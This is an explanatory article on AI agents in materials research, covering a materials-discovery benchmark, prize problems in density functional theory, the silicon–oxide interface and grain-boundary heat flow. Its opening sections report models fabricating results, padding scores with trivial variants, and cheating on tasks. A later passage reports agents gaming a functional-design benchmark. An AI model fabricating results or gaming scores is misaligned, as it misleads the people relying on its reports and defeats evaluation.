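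Such numbers can be hard to spot. The company shows part of a table from a Fable 5 run on diamanes, thin sheets of diamond-like carbon with hydrogen on both faces. The two-layer sheet has a simulated conductivity of 684, and the four-layer sheet has 658. The three-layer sheet is listed at 660, with the note "never measured". That figure is believable, so anyone who saw only the final results, including a prize judge, would have no reason to question it.

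The diamanes also gave the model a milder way to collect points, because each extra layer of carbon changes the chemical formula, so each sheet counts as a different material. Fable 5's running commentary includes the remark that each new composition "adds a ~0.74-scoring candidate with a proven recipe template". This doesn't break any obvious rule, but a chip maker would learn very little from the fifth sheet after seeing the first four.

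The company found that OpenAI's models cheated less than the Claude models but became "agitated/fatigued/confused" during long runs. In one summary of its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it might need some time to relax and listed a calming walk among the options. This shows that Terra had lost track of the task, though it doesn't prove that a model can feel tired.

Independent observers have also seen Terra get stuck. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* describes the model's behavior in a long experiment where AI agents from several companies worked together. An automated notice repeatedly flagged Terra as idle, and Terra replied every time. On 18 and 19 August, it sent nearly the same reply dozens of times a day. It also asked other models to stop mentioning the notice, thanked them and declared the matter closed, but they often mentioned it again in their next summary.

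But OpenAI's models are not generally more honest than Anthropic's. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. R&D World reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model and could not produce a reliable result. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

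There are two likely reasons why Sol did so much worse in METR's test. Software tasks may offer it more tempting shortcuts than a search for materials does, or Discovered Materials may have missed some of Sol's cheating. The company looks for suspicious behaviour in the models' logs and then closes the loophole, so it can only correct for the tricks it has noticed. Even the supercells, a fairly crude trick, fooled it at first.

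### The trial on the prize problems

The models did much worse on the five prize problems, though far less is known about those tests. According to Schock, the models had internet access and worked by themselves for several days on each problem. The only public result is Sridhar's statement that they made hardly any progress. The company has not published the models' names, their instructions, the number of attempts or the work they produced. Nor has it said who assessed the work or what would have counted as progress.

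The result is still believable. In Material Discovery Bench, an agent can simulate a crystal, see that its conductivity is too low and try another, but an agent working on a theory of the cuprates has no similar way to check its progress. Other science benchmarks avoid this problem by using tasks whose results a computer can check. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, for example, has 70 tasks based on scientists' own work and grades the results with hidden tests. Nobody can write a complete test like that for a problem whose answer is unknown.

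Experts in the *Guangming Daily* article put a good AI model at about the level of a new doctoral student in materials science. It can read the literature, process data and propose a reasonable plan, but it cannot yet judge which direction is worth trying or which odd result is worth following up. Solving the prize problems depends most on these skills. They also matter in the benchmark, where the models proposed hundreds of materials but rarely chose one they could explain how to make.

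Schock takes the failed trial as a reason to doubt that AI will soon solve basic research problems in passing. A few days' work by unnamed models is weak evidence for that, since a good physicist would probably also make little progress on the cuprates in a few days. The trial does suggest that experts hadn't overlooked an easy answer to any of the five problems, which was worth checking before offering $200,000 for each.

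The August results are also out of date. They don't include Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since released, or Astra, a newer model for which OpenAI has reported a test result. A newer model won't necessarily be better in every way. According to R&D World, Fable 5.1 gave an answer when it was wrong more often than its predecessor did. That would be a serious weakness in a task where Fable 5 already made up its results. To measure progress properly, the company would have to give old and new models the same tools, instructions and time. If it published those details, outsiders could repeat the comparison.

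## Can density functional theory be made more accurate?

Several groups made DFT more accurate in 2026. The difficulty of the prize problem depends on how large an improvement is required, which Schock does not specify. AI agents have already found versions of DFT with errors on molecules about 10% smaller than those of a leading version. A version that worked equally well for metals, insulators and magnetic oxides would be a major advance. Researchers probably cannot make a version that is both exact and fast for every possible material. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that computing the exact version is, in the general case, as hard as problems that even quantum computers are not expected to solve quickly.

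### From many electrons to one density

A full quantum description of a material is its wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of its electrons. Each electron has three coordinates, so the wavefunction of a single silicon atom, with 14 electrons, depends on 42 coordinates. With only ten grid values for each coordinate, a computer would have to store 10⁴² numbers. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons. The electron density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are, so the same grid needs only a thousand numbers.

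In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density is enough. Suppose that two different arrangements of nuclei gave their electrons the same density n in the state of lowest energy. Call the energies E₁ and E₂, and the electrical potentials of the nuclei v₁ and v₂. The electrons' wavefunction in the second arrangement is not the best one for the first, so using it there must give an energy above E₁. The same is true the other way round:

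E₁ < E₂ + ∫ (v₁ − v₂) n

E₂ < E₁ + ∫ (v₂ − v₁) n

Adding the two lines cancels the integrals and leaves E₁ + E₂ < E₁ + E₂, which is impossible. Each density therefore belongs to only one arrangement of nuclei, and in principle it determines everything about the material, including its energy.

The theorem guarantees that a rule for getting the energy from the density exists, but doesn't supply it. Such a rule, which turns a whole function into one number, is called a functional. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham found a way to calculate most of it. They replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel each other but have the same total density. For fixed nuclei, the energy of the electrons is then

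E = T + V + U + Exc

- T is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons.
- V is the attraction between the electrons and the nuclei, ∫ v(r) n(r) dr.
- U is the electrical repulsion within the electron cloud, ½ ∬ n(r) n(r′) / |r − r′| dr dr′.
- Exc is the exchange-correlation energy, which contains everything else.

Exchange is the effect of a quantum rule that keeps electrons of the same spin apart. Correlation covers the other ways electrons avoid each other. Exc also includes the difference between T and the real kinetic energy. Exc is a fairly small part of the total energy, but the energies of chemical bonds are also small, so an error in Exc can easily spoil a prediction.

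A calculation starts from a guessed electron density and works out the potential acting on a single electron. The computer solves the equation for one electron in that potential, fills the lowest energy levels and adds up their densities. It repeats this with the new density until the density stops changing. In the faster versions of DFT, a calculation with twice as many electrons takes about eight times as long, which is why the method can handle thousands of electrons.

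### The ladder of approximations

The simplest functional is the local density approximation, or LDA. It treats each point in a material as if it were part of a uniform gas of electrons with the same density:

Exc = ∫ n(r) ε(n(r)) dr

Here ε is the exchange-correlation energy per electron of the uniform gas, which physicists know accurately from simulations. The approximation works surprisingly well, but real electron densities are far from uniform. Later functionals use more information and usually require more computation. Chemists picture them as the rungs of a ladder.

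*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) compares many functionals on the band gaps of 15 semiconductors and insulators, including silicon. The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current. The table shows how the average error falls from lower-level to higher-level functionals.

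| Rung | What it adds | Example | Average band-gap error (eV) | Work for twice the electrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local density (LDA) | The density at each point | LDA | 1.41 | 8 times |
| Generalised gradient (GGA) | How steeply the density changes | PBE | 1.18 | 8 times |
| Meta-GGA | The kinetic energy of the electrons at each point | SCAN | 0.96 | 8 times |
| Hybrid | A share of exact exchange | HSE | 0.44 | 16 times |

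The first three rungs are called semilocal because the energy at a point depends only on conditions at that point or right next to it. Exact exchange links distant points. Hybrids take a lot of computing time because the computer has to calculate exact exchange from the orbitals, the individual wavefunctions of the imaginary electrons.

A functional on a higher rung is not always more accurate. The hybrid ωB97M-V is one of the most accurate functionals for molecules, but a close variant of it missed the 15 band gaps by 3.5 eV on average, far worse than LDA. The variant uses full exact exchange between distant points, which ignores how the electrons in between weaken that interaction in a solid.

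Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* that the choice of functional can leave the predicted rate of ammonia production on a catalyst uncertain by a factor of up to 100. The rate depends exponentially on an energy barrier, so at room temperature an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole (0.043 eV per molecule) in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. Chemists say a calculation with a smaller error than this has "chemical accuracy".

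### Why silicon's band gap comes out too small

Silicon's measured band gap is about 1.17 eV near absolute zero. DFT gives about 0.6 eV with PBE, the most common functional for solids. A semiconductor with a gap that small would be a poor material for chips, because at room temperature it would contain tens of thousands of times as many free electrons as silicon.

Part of the problem is self-interaction. A hydrogen atom has one electron, so it has nothing to repel. But U includes the repulsion between parts of the electron's own charge cloud, about 8.5 eV. The exact Exc is −8.5 eV, which cancels this completely. LDA gives about −7.9 eV, so 0.6 eV of false repulsion remains. In larger systems, this leftover repulsion spreads electrons out too much and raises the energy of the filled levels, which narrows the gap.

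A hybrid reduces the error because exact exchange cancels the self-repulsion. Meta-GGAs can remove only part of the error. According to *Balanced and broadly-normed meta-generalized gradient approximation* (2026), they can correctly give zero correlation energy for any single electron, but their exchange energy cannot be exact for every one-electron density.

The other part of the problem would remain even with a perfect Exc. The measured gap depends on the material's energy with its normal number of electrons N, with one more, and with one fewer.

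gap = E(N + 1) + E(N − 1) − 2E(N)

A standard calculation estimates the band gap as the difference between the lowest empty level and the highest filled level of the imaginary electrons, which Kohn and Sham introduced only to get the density and energy right. In the exact theory, the potential acting on these electrons jumps by a constant when an electron is added across the gap. This jump is called the derivative discontinuity, and the measured gap is the difference between the levels plus the jump. LDA and PBE have no jump because their Exc changes smoothly with the density. Calculations in the 1980s suggested that the jump accounts for most of the missing half electronvolt in silicon.

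An entrant could therefore find the exact functional, use it in the usual way and still get the wrong gap for silicon. Hybrids and meta-GGAs partly avoid this because their energy depends on the orbitals as well as the density, so their levels can include some of the jump. *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) reports that LAK, a recent meta-GGA, predicts band gaps about as well as HSE with the computing time of a semilocal functional.

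Researchers can also correct the band gap after the calculation. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, trained a single machine-learning model to do this for two common functionals. The corrected gaps are close to experiment, and nearly as accurate as those from hybrids or from GW, a method for excited electrons that needs much more computation. This is useful for screening materials, but it doesn't change the density, the energy or the forces on the atoms. The prize rules would have to specify whether such a correction counts as an improvement to DFT.

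A band gap that is too small usually makes the calculated dielectric constant too large, so a good insulator could appear to exceed Discovered Materials' limit of 10 and never reach the laboratory.

### Strongly correlated materials

The errors are worst in materials whose electrons strongly restrict each other's movement. Lanthanum copper oxide, the parent compound of the first cuprate superconductors, is an insulator with a gap of about 2 eV, but LDA calculations predict a metal. Each copper atom has one electron that could move to the next copper atom, but repulsion from the electron already there would raise the energy by several electronvolts, so each electron stays where it is. The average density is almost the same whether the electrons are stuck or moving freely, and a semilocal functional uses little other information.

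Physicists often add an energy penalty, called U (not the U above), for two electrons on the same atom. They borrow it from the Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons on a grid of atoms. This method, DFT+U, can restore the gap, but Abdallah and colleagues point out that the penalty needs tuning for each system. A researcher studying a known oxide can adjust U until the result matches experiment, but a hypothetical material has no experimental results to match.

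### Machine-learned functionals

A neural network can learn an approximate Exc from accurate examples. The best-known early attempt is DM21, which DeepMind published in 2021. Its training data included small molecules and fictitious atoms with fractional numbers of electrons. The exact theory predicts the energies of these atoms, and they expose both self-interaction and some of the errors that approximations make when electrons are strongly correlated.

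DM21 did well on molecular benchmarks but was not widely adopted. It is a complicated hybrid and slow to run. Abdallah and colleagues also cite numerical instability and trouble with systems unlike its training data.

Microsoft's Skala is a neural-network functional that avoids exact exchange. It takes the same inputs as a meta-GGA at each grid point. It then passes information from each point to a hub at the nearest atom and back again, so the energy at one point can depend on the density at others. When Luise and colleagues removed this step, the average error roughly doubled.

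Training a functional is harder than fitting a curve because the functional also determines the density it is applied to. The team first trained Skala on densities from an existing hybrid functional, then on densities that Skala produced. They trained the current version, Skala-1.1, on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly between small molecules, calculated with accurate wavefunction methods. The first version used about 150,000.

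The usual test is GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of molecular energies. Skala-1.1 has a weighted average error of 2.80 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V and 3.97 for DM21. It was the best of eight functionals on 32 of the 55 sets. On a graphics processor, Skala takes at most 30% longer than a standard meta-GGA for the exchange-correlation step, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala. This breaks with the ladder, on which better accuracy for molecules had usually required more computation.

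Skala still has trouble with self-interaction. Its error on the set designed to expose this problem is 12.7, which is lower than the errors of the semilocal functionals in the comparison but higher than the best hybrid's 8.7.

Skala was not trained on crystals, so Pototschnig and colleagues tested whether its accuracy would carry over to them. In their most accurate calculations, its error on the 15 band gaps averaged 0.43 eV, about the same as HSE's. It also gave good energies for 13 forms of ice. But in another test, it predicted sizes that were too small for all ten simple crystals, by about 1% for silicon and 3% for lithium chloride, and it predicted that all ten were stiffer than they are. The stiffness error would matter to Discovered Materials because stiffness affects the vibrations that carry heat.

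Abdallah and colleagues included metals from the start, training their functional, CIDER26SS, on molecules and on new calculations for metals and metal surfaces. They then tested it on carbon monoxide on platinum, a long-standing problem for semilocal functionals. The molecule sits directly above a platinum atom, but these functionals put it in the hollow between several atoms. CIDER26SS gave the right position and a good binding energy, even when trained without any data on solid platinum or its surfaces. The training data still covered other metals, so the test shows that the functional can generalize to a similar material. The team also reports improvements for cases less like the training data, including transition metal oxides.

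### Functionals designed by AI agents

AI agents offer another way to improve DFT besides neural networks. An agent can write a new formula, have a program fit its constants to data, read the score and try again. This problem suits agents much better than the other four prize problems do because every attempt gets a score within minutes.

*Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (Duston, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search at ByteDance, which started from ωB97M-V. The best functional it found, SAFS26-a, has an error about 9% lower than ωB97M-V's. In November, *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) reported O159, a functional found by agents running on Claude Opus 5.5. Its error on the test data is 11.7% lower than ωB97M-V's.

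These gains look smaller beside GAS22, which came from an evolutionary search in 2022 that used random changes and no language model. The ByteDance figure of 9% combines the test data with the validation data, which the search had used to choose between formulas. On the test data alone, GAS22 beats the best agent-designed functional in both studies:

| Functional | Test error, Duston and colleagues (kcal/mol) | Test error, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (kcal/mol) |
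|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | 3.64 | 4.31 |
| Best from agents | 3.41 (SAFS26-a) | 3.81 (O159) |
| GAS22 | 3.19 | 3.59 |

GAS22 no longer led on a broader collection of 36 datasets, where O159 was slightly more accurate. But O159 was not significantly more accurate than ωB97M-V there. Most of O159's gain on the original test came from a part modelled on GAS22. A version of O159 without the agents' new term had an error of 3.87.

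The ByteDance agents also gamed the benchmark. When the team didn't enforce four basic physical and numerical requirements, every top-scoring functional broke at least three. In some functionals, swapping the two directions of electron spin changed the energy, which is physically impossible. Enforcing the requirements helped, but a longer search still fitted the validation data too closely. Between 400 and 800 rounds, the validation score improved slightly while the test error got much worse.

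Both searches used data on molecules and kept ωB97M-V's exact exchange fixed, so their functionals would probably also have ωB97M-V's large errors for solids. The agent in *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* worked on a problem closer to the company's. It revised r2SCAN, a meta-GGA that works for both molecules and solids, to give larger band gaps. It used physical constraints and simple model systems, without fitting the formula to any molecule or solid.

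### Will more data be enough?

The best argument for more data is that it has already corrected one of Skala's weaknesses. An early version, trained on molecules at rest and on reaction paths, predicted bond lengths no better than a GGA. After the team added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules to the training data, Skala matched or beat the best hybrids. Training on distorted crystals might correct its lattice sizes in the same way. All ten lattice errors are in the same direction, which suggests a consistent bias that training could remove.

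With more training data, Skala also came to follow a physical rule that nobody had built into it. Correlation must increase the electrons' kinetic energy, because electrons have to move faster to avoid each other. Skala mostly violated this rule when it was trained only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms, but followed it when trained on the full set.

Equally good data is hard to get for solids. The wavefunction methods that supplied Skala's examples are practical for small molecules but usually require far too much computation for crystals. For their metals, Abdallah and colleagues used the random phase approximation, which requires less. It is a respected reference for surfaces, but a functional trained on its results will tend to reproduce its errors. Abdallah and colleagues also argue that materials are chemically much more varied than molecules, so a training set has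 more to cover.

For this reason, many physicists prefer to design functionals for solids from exact constraints, which are rules that the true Exc must obey. SCAN satisfies all 17 that were known to apply to a meta-GGA. A functional designed this way is less accurate for molecules than one fitted to thousands of them, but it is usually more dependable for a new solid. CIDER26SS combines the two approaches, with some constraints built in and the rest learned. This seems the most promising route for ordinary metals and semiconductors.

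Strongly correlated materials are harder because accurate training examples barely exist. Even among small molecules, Skala's error is larger for those with more strongly correlated electrons. On a standard test of 200 molecules, its average error is 0.92 kilocalories per mole for the 183 that its training methods can describe well. The overall average of 1.23 implies an error of about 4.6 for the other 17, which are more strongly correlated. Luise and colleagues expect that producing accurate data for strongly correlated systems on a large scale will need scientific and computational advances, so a better functional for the cuprates would probably require a better reference method first.

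## What is the atomic structure where silicon meets its oxide?

Physicists know roughly what the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide looks like, but not exactly how its atoms are bonded. The crystal changes to oxide over about half a nanometre, and very few atoms are missing a bond. A recent simulation reproduces the width of this layer, but has about 26 times as many missing bonds as experimenters have measured.

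The prize is for a numerical method that gives this structure, but Schock doesn't report how accurate it must be. Models that fit most of the measurements have existed for about 20 years, so the advisers presumably want a method that can predict the structure without relying on those measurements.

### Why the boundary matters

A transistor is a switch whose gate, a small electrode, sits on a thin insulator above the silicon. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the top few nanometres of the silicon, where they carry current between two contacts. The current therefore runs beside the interface. Bumps there slow the electrons, and a defect that traps an electron shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches.

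Much of silicon's success comes from the oxide that grows on it in hot oxygen, because the interface between them has so few defects. In newer transistors, most of the gate insulator is a material with a higher dielectric constant, such as hafnium oxide. But manufacturers still grow a very thin layer of silicon dioxide first because it makes the transistor work much better, as Cvitkovich, Waldhör and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dynamic modeling of Si(100) thermal oxidation*. In an oxide one or two nanometres thick, the transition layer between the silicon and the oxide makes up a large part of the thickness.

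### A crystal joined to a glass

A silicon atom forms four bonds. In the crystal, all four go to other silicon atoms. In the oxide, they go to oxygen atoms, each of which links two silicon atoms. The oxide has fewer than half as many silicon atoms in the same volume, so the crystal's surface has more bonds than the oxide can connect to. The atoms at the boundary either pair up the spare bonds or leave them empty.

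Because the oxide is a glass, any two patches of the interface differ in detail. A description of the interface's structure therefore has to be statistical, with measures such as how many silicon atoms have one, two or three oxygen neighbours, how rough the boundary is and how often a bond is missing. These statistics depend on the temperature and pressure at which the oxide grew.

### What experiments can and cannot see

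Much of the evidence on bonding comes from photoemission. X-rays knock electrons out of the atoms, and the energy of each electron shows how tightly it was bound. In the usual interpretation, each oxygen neighbour raises the binding energy of a silicon atom's electrons by about 1 eV. Physicists therefore split the signal into peaks for silicon atoms with one, two, three and four oxygen neighbours, and use the first three peaks to count the partly oxidised atoms.

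Santonen, Granroth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Role of Local Structural Variation in X-ray Photoelectron Spectrum of Silicon Oxide* that these counts are unreliable. They wore away a 40-nanometre oxide with argon ions, about 0.2 nanometres at a time, and worked out the signal from each layer. They also simulated oxides with different amounts of oxygen and calculated 5,000 binding energies for each. In an oxide with one oxygen atom per silicon atom, the silicon energies spread continuously over about 5 eV, because atoms up to half a nanometre away also affect them. The supposedly separate peaks therefore overlap too much to count. The simulated oxides were uniform glasses cooled very quickly from a melt, so the spread at a real interface may be smaller. Still, the result is a good reason to compare a model's whole calculated spectrum with experiment, instead of comparing counts.

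Electron microscopy and related techniques measure the interface as about 0.5 nanometres wide, or roughly two silicon–silicon bond lengths. The electronic properties change over a similar distance. In calculations from *Electronic Properties of the Si/SiO2 Interface from First Principles* (2000), the oxide's energy gap becomes much smaller within 0.5 nanometres of the silicon, so the first layer of oxide is a poorer insulator than the rest.

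Physicists have long disagreed about how orderly this layer is. Different experiments have suggested a gradual change, a sharp boundary and even a thin crystalline oxide. None shows which atoms are bonded to each other, because each averages over many atoms.

The most important defect is the dangling bond, which occurs when a silicon atom has only three neighbours. The fourth bond holds an unpaired electron and can trap charge. The electron also acts as a tiny magnet, so physicists can count these defects by electron spin resonance. Cvitkovich, Fehringer and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Force Field for Thermal Oxidation of Silicon*, cite a measured density of 0.05 per square nanometre, or about one for every 140 surface silicon atoms. Manufacturers heat chips in hydrogen, which bonds to these atoms and makes most of the defects harmless. About 10¹⁰ active defects per square centimetre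 can remain, or one for every 70,000 surface atoms.

### Early computer models

Pasquarello, Hybertsen and Car (1995), in *Si 2p Core-Level Shifts at the Si(001)-SiO2 Interface*, modeled the interface by attaching silicon to tridymite, a crystalline form of the oxide, instead of to glass, and letting the atoms settle. In 1998 the same three physicists simulated the oxidation of three layers of silicon, using quantum mechanics to calculate the forces as the atoms moved. The resulting interface had more silicon atoms than they expected. Oxygen atoms briefly bonded to three silicon atoms instead of two, which let the network rearrange itself without leaving dangling bonds. At the time, such simulations could follow only about a hundred atoms for a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so they could show how the interface avoids defects but not how often defects still form.

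Methods that need less computation let researchers search more structures. In *Structure and oxidation kinetics of the Si(100)-SiO2 interface*, Ng and Vanderbilt generated a disordered interface using a simple formula for the forces between atoms, then refined it with DFT. Their transition layer was about 2 nanometres thick, four times the measured width.

Tu and Tersoff, in *Structure and energetics of the Si-SiO2 interface*, simplified the problem further. They treated the material as a network in which every silicon atom has four bonds and every oxygen atom has two. The bonds behave like springs:

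E = ½ Σ k_b (b − b₀)² + ½ Σ k_θ (cos θ − cos θ₀)²

The first sum is the energy needed to stretch each bond from its preferred length b₀ to its actual length b. The second is the energy needed to bend each angle θ away from its preferred value θ₀. The constants k_b and k_θ set the stiffness of the bonds and angles. At each step, the computer switches bonds between nearby atoms, lets the atoms settle and calculates the change in energy, ΔE. It accepts any switch that lowers the energy, and accepts the others with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Accepting some switches that raise the energy keeps the search from getting stuck in the first reasonable structure.

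The simulations used 160 or 640 atoms and ran for up to 300,000 steps, which do not correspond to real time. In all ten 160-atom runs, an oxygen atom bridged each pair of silicon atoms at the edge of the crystal. This uses up half the crystal's spare bonds and removes the mismatch with the oxide. The 640-atom runs usually got stuck with about three quarters of the bridges in place, but the energy fell each time another one formed.

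The bridges can line up in stripes or form a checkerboard pattern. The stripes have a slightly lower energy, at 6.8 ± 1.3 thousandths of an eV per square ångström (an ångström is 0.1 nanometres) compared with 9.5 ± 1.9 for the checkerboard, though the error ranges overlap. Stripes would explain why X-ray diffraction had found a regular pattern less than 0.6 nanometres thick. A crystalline oxide would have a much higher energy, about 29 in the same units, so Tu and Tersoff concluded that the order stops at the interface.

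The explanation is elegant, but the ideal structure is probably too uniform. In it, every silicon atom at the edge of the crystal has exactly two oxygen neighbours, while photoemission suggests a mixture of one, two and three. Later simulations with more realistic forces also produced this mixture, and in them sharp interfaces were unstable. The method also cannot predict dangling bonds, because its rules exclude them.

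Another approach is to build the measurements into the model. *Atomistic model structure of the Si(100)-SiO2 interface* describes a disordered interface that matches photoemission, X-ray and ion-scattering data. This interface has no missing bonds, and the disorder extends about two atomic layers into the silicon. But the same approach has produced several interfaces that fit the data and differ in how ordered the transition layer is, so the measurements narrow down the possible structures without determining a single one.

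### Growing the oxide in a simulation

A simulation of oxidation starts with bare silicon and adds oxygen, so the structure does not depend on a researcher's guess. In the DFT simulations that Cvitkovich, Waldhör and colleagues published in 2023, an oxygen molecule landed on silicon at 1,000 kelvin and split within about a quarter of a picosecond. The atoms were vibrating, so each molecule landed a little differently and the oxide was disordered from the first layer. The simulated surface was only 1.55 nanometres on each side. DFT was practical for only a few picoseconds, so after 13 molecules the team switched to a faster approximation and used it to grow an oxide 0.85 nanometres thick.

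An older explanation for the low number of defects comes from calculations in *Atomic dynamics and defect evolution during oxygen precipitation and oxidation of silicon* (1999). They suggested that the growing oxide pushes silicon atoms out of the interface, which removes defects without creating dangling bonds. Cvitkovich and colleagues tested this and found that pushing an atom out would take about 7.5 eV, so it would almost never happen at 1,000 kelvin, at least in the earliest stage of growth.

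### How a machine-learned potential is trained

A machine-learned potential can simulate a larger area for longer because it doesn't calculate the electrons. It treats the total energy as a sum of contributions, one from each atom, and each contribution depends only on the atom's neighbours within about half a nanometre. It is trained on arrangements of atoms whose energies and forces were calculated with DFT. For a new arrangement, it estimates each atom's contribution from similar surroundings in the training data.

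The same Vienna group trained its 2024 potential on about 900 DFT calculations of silicon, silicon dioxide, oxygen gas and partly oxidised surfaces. The group used it to simulate the oxidation of a surface measuring 6 by 6 nanometres, 15 times the area of the earlier DFT cell. They also simulated 1.4 nanoseconds of oxidation at 1,000 kelvin on a smaller surface. Real oxidation takes seconds or longer, so they raised the oxygen pressure to 50 bar to speed up the simulated reaction.

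| Property | Experiment | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the transition layer (nm) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Density of the transition layer (g/cm³) | 2.36–2.41 | 2.37 |
| Density of the oxide above it (g/cm³) | 2.24–2.36 | 2.5 |
| Silicon–oxygen bond length (nm) | 0.162 | 0.168 |
| Dangling bonds per nm² | 0.05 | 1.3 |

An older potential with hand-built formulas gave a transition layer of 1 nanometre, so the machine-learned one is a clear improvement. Its main failure is the dangling bonds. Part of the mismatch with experiment may arise because spin resonance detects only some of these defects and because real samples contain hydrogen, which the simulation left out. Cvitkovich and colleagues also suspect that many of the defects would heal if the simulation ran for microseconds.

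A potential is only reliable for surroundings like those in its training data, and an interface has an enormous variety of them. Erhard, Rohrer and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling atomic and nanoscale structure in the silicon-oxygen system*, dealt with this through active learning, in which the potential's own simulations show where it needs more data:

1. Train two to four potentials on the same data and run a large simulation.
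2. Find the atoms for which their predictions disagree, since the training data probably cover those surroundings badly.
3. Cut out each such atom with its neighbours. Hold these in place while melting and cooling the material around them, so that the piece fits into a cell small enough for DFT.
4. Run DFT on the cell, add the result to the training data and train again.

The final set had 11,428 structures with about 1.3 million atoms in total. The resulting potential runs about 100 times faster than the type the Vienna group used. The team tested it on silicon monoxide, which is made of tiny regions of silicon and silicon dioxide and is therefore full of interfaces. The simulated silicon regions were 2.4 to 5.4 nanometres across, depending on how fast the team cooled the melt. In electron microscope images, the regions are 3 to 4 nanometres across.

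Even so, the potential is weakest for disordered mixtures with less oxygen than silicon dioxide, like those in the transition layer, which matter most for the prize problem. Its typical energy error is 0.038 eV per atom for these mixtures, compared with about 0.001 for crystalline silicon dioxide. It also predicts that removing an atom from crystalline silicon takes 2.8 eV, while the DFT calculations it was trained on give 4.1 eV.

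More data will not necessarily fix such errors. When the Vienna group added more structures, their potential got worse, which they attributed to overfitting. Both potentials also inherit DFT's own errors, and they cover silicon and oxygen but cannot properly simulate the hydrogen treatment. *Atomic cluster expansion potential for the Si-H system* (2025) covers silicon and hydrogen, but simulating the treated interface requires one model that covers all three elements.

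### One defect in ten thousand square nanometres

A square centimetre contains 10¹⁴ square nanometres. With 10¹⁰ active defects per square centimetre, there is one for every 10,000 square nanometres, the area of a square 100 nanometres on each side. The table shows how many defects each simulation would contain if it matched experiment.

| | Area (nm²) | Time | Defects before hydrogen | Active defects after hydrogen |
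|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT simulation | 2.4 | Picoseconds | 0.12 | 0.00024 |
| Machine-learned potential | 36 | Nanoseconds | 1.8 | 0.0036 |
| Real patch, 100 × 100 nm | 10,000 | Seconds or longer | 500 | 1 |

An accurate DFT cell would almost always contain no defects, because a single one would make the defect density about 4,000 times too high. So researchers who study a defect usually add it by hand. *First-Principles Study on Leakage Current through Si/SiO2 Interface* (2008), for example, compares a perfect interface with versions that contain a dangling bond or extra hydrogen. This approach can show how a defect affects the current, but not how many defects there will be.

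The machine-learned simulation is already large enough to test the density of dangling bonds before hydrogen treatment, because it should contain about two. After treatment, a simulation would need to cover 100 by 100 nanometres to include even one. With 5 nanometres of silicon and 2 of oxide, it would contain about 4 million atoms, which a fast potential can handle on a large computer.

Time is the harder problem. The computer recalculates the forces every femtosecond (a thousandth of a picosecond), so simulating one second of oxidation would take 10¹⁵ steps. Each step depends on the one before, so adding processors can make each step faster but cannot run the steps at the same time.

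An entrant could avoid simulating every step by calculating how much energy it takes to create or heal each kind of defect, and then working out how many should remain. But small errors in energy become large errors in the count, because the number of defects in equilibrium is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy needed to make one. At 1,000 kelvin, an error of 0.1 eV changes the count by a factor of about three. An error of 1.3 eV, like the one Erhard and colleagues' potential makes for a missing silicon atom, would change it by a factor of about three million.

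Another way around the time limit is to search for the structures with the lowest energy. *Predicting Interface Structure using the Minima Hopping Method* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines such a search with a machine-learned potential. But the real interface may not be the lowest-energy structure, because oxidation can end before the atoms reach that arrangement.

### What a successful method would have to match

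A successful method should reproduce the interface's width, densities, roughness and photoemission spectrum. Several existing models do much of this, so predicting the number of dangling bonds before and after hydrogen treatment would be a more demanding test.

The method should also work on cases not used to develop it. Most chips use the (100) face of the silicon crystal. Surface atoms are arranged differently on the (111) face, where *Direct Observation of Site-specific Valence Electronic Structure at Interface* describes a sharp boundary in which most partly oxidised silicon atoms have one or three oxygen neighbours. A method developed on (100) should predict the (111) spectrum without adjustment. It should also predict how the number of defects changes with growth temperature, which could help a chip maker choose better conditions.

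## Can heat flow be predicted from a material's grains?

Researchers can use the size of a material's grains to estimate how well it conducts heat, but only if they know how strongly the boundaries between grains resist heat flow. They usually estimate this resistance by fitting a model to measurements of the same material, and estimates for diamond differ by a factor of ten.

According to Schock, the method the prize asks for should help engineers design better heat spreaders, layers that carry heat sideways from a small hot spot so that it can leave over a larger area. Formulas that link grains to heat flow already exist, so the advisers presumably want one that works for a new material without being refitted.

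### Why chip makers care about grains

Diamond would make an excellent heat-spreading insulator for stacked chips, but it usually grows at 650 to 1,000°C, and a finished chip can withstand only about 400°C. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *High Thermal Conductivity of Back-End-of-Line Compatible Diamond Films*, grew diamond films below 400°C. The films, 760 and 1,000 nanometres thick, had conductivities of about 73 and 86 watts per metre per kelvin. That is more than 50 times that of silicon dioxide, but only about 4% of a single diamond crystal's 2,200.

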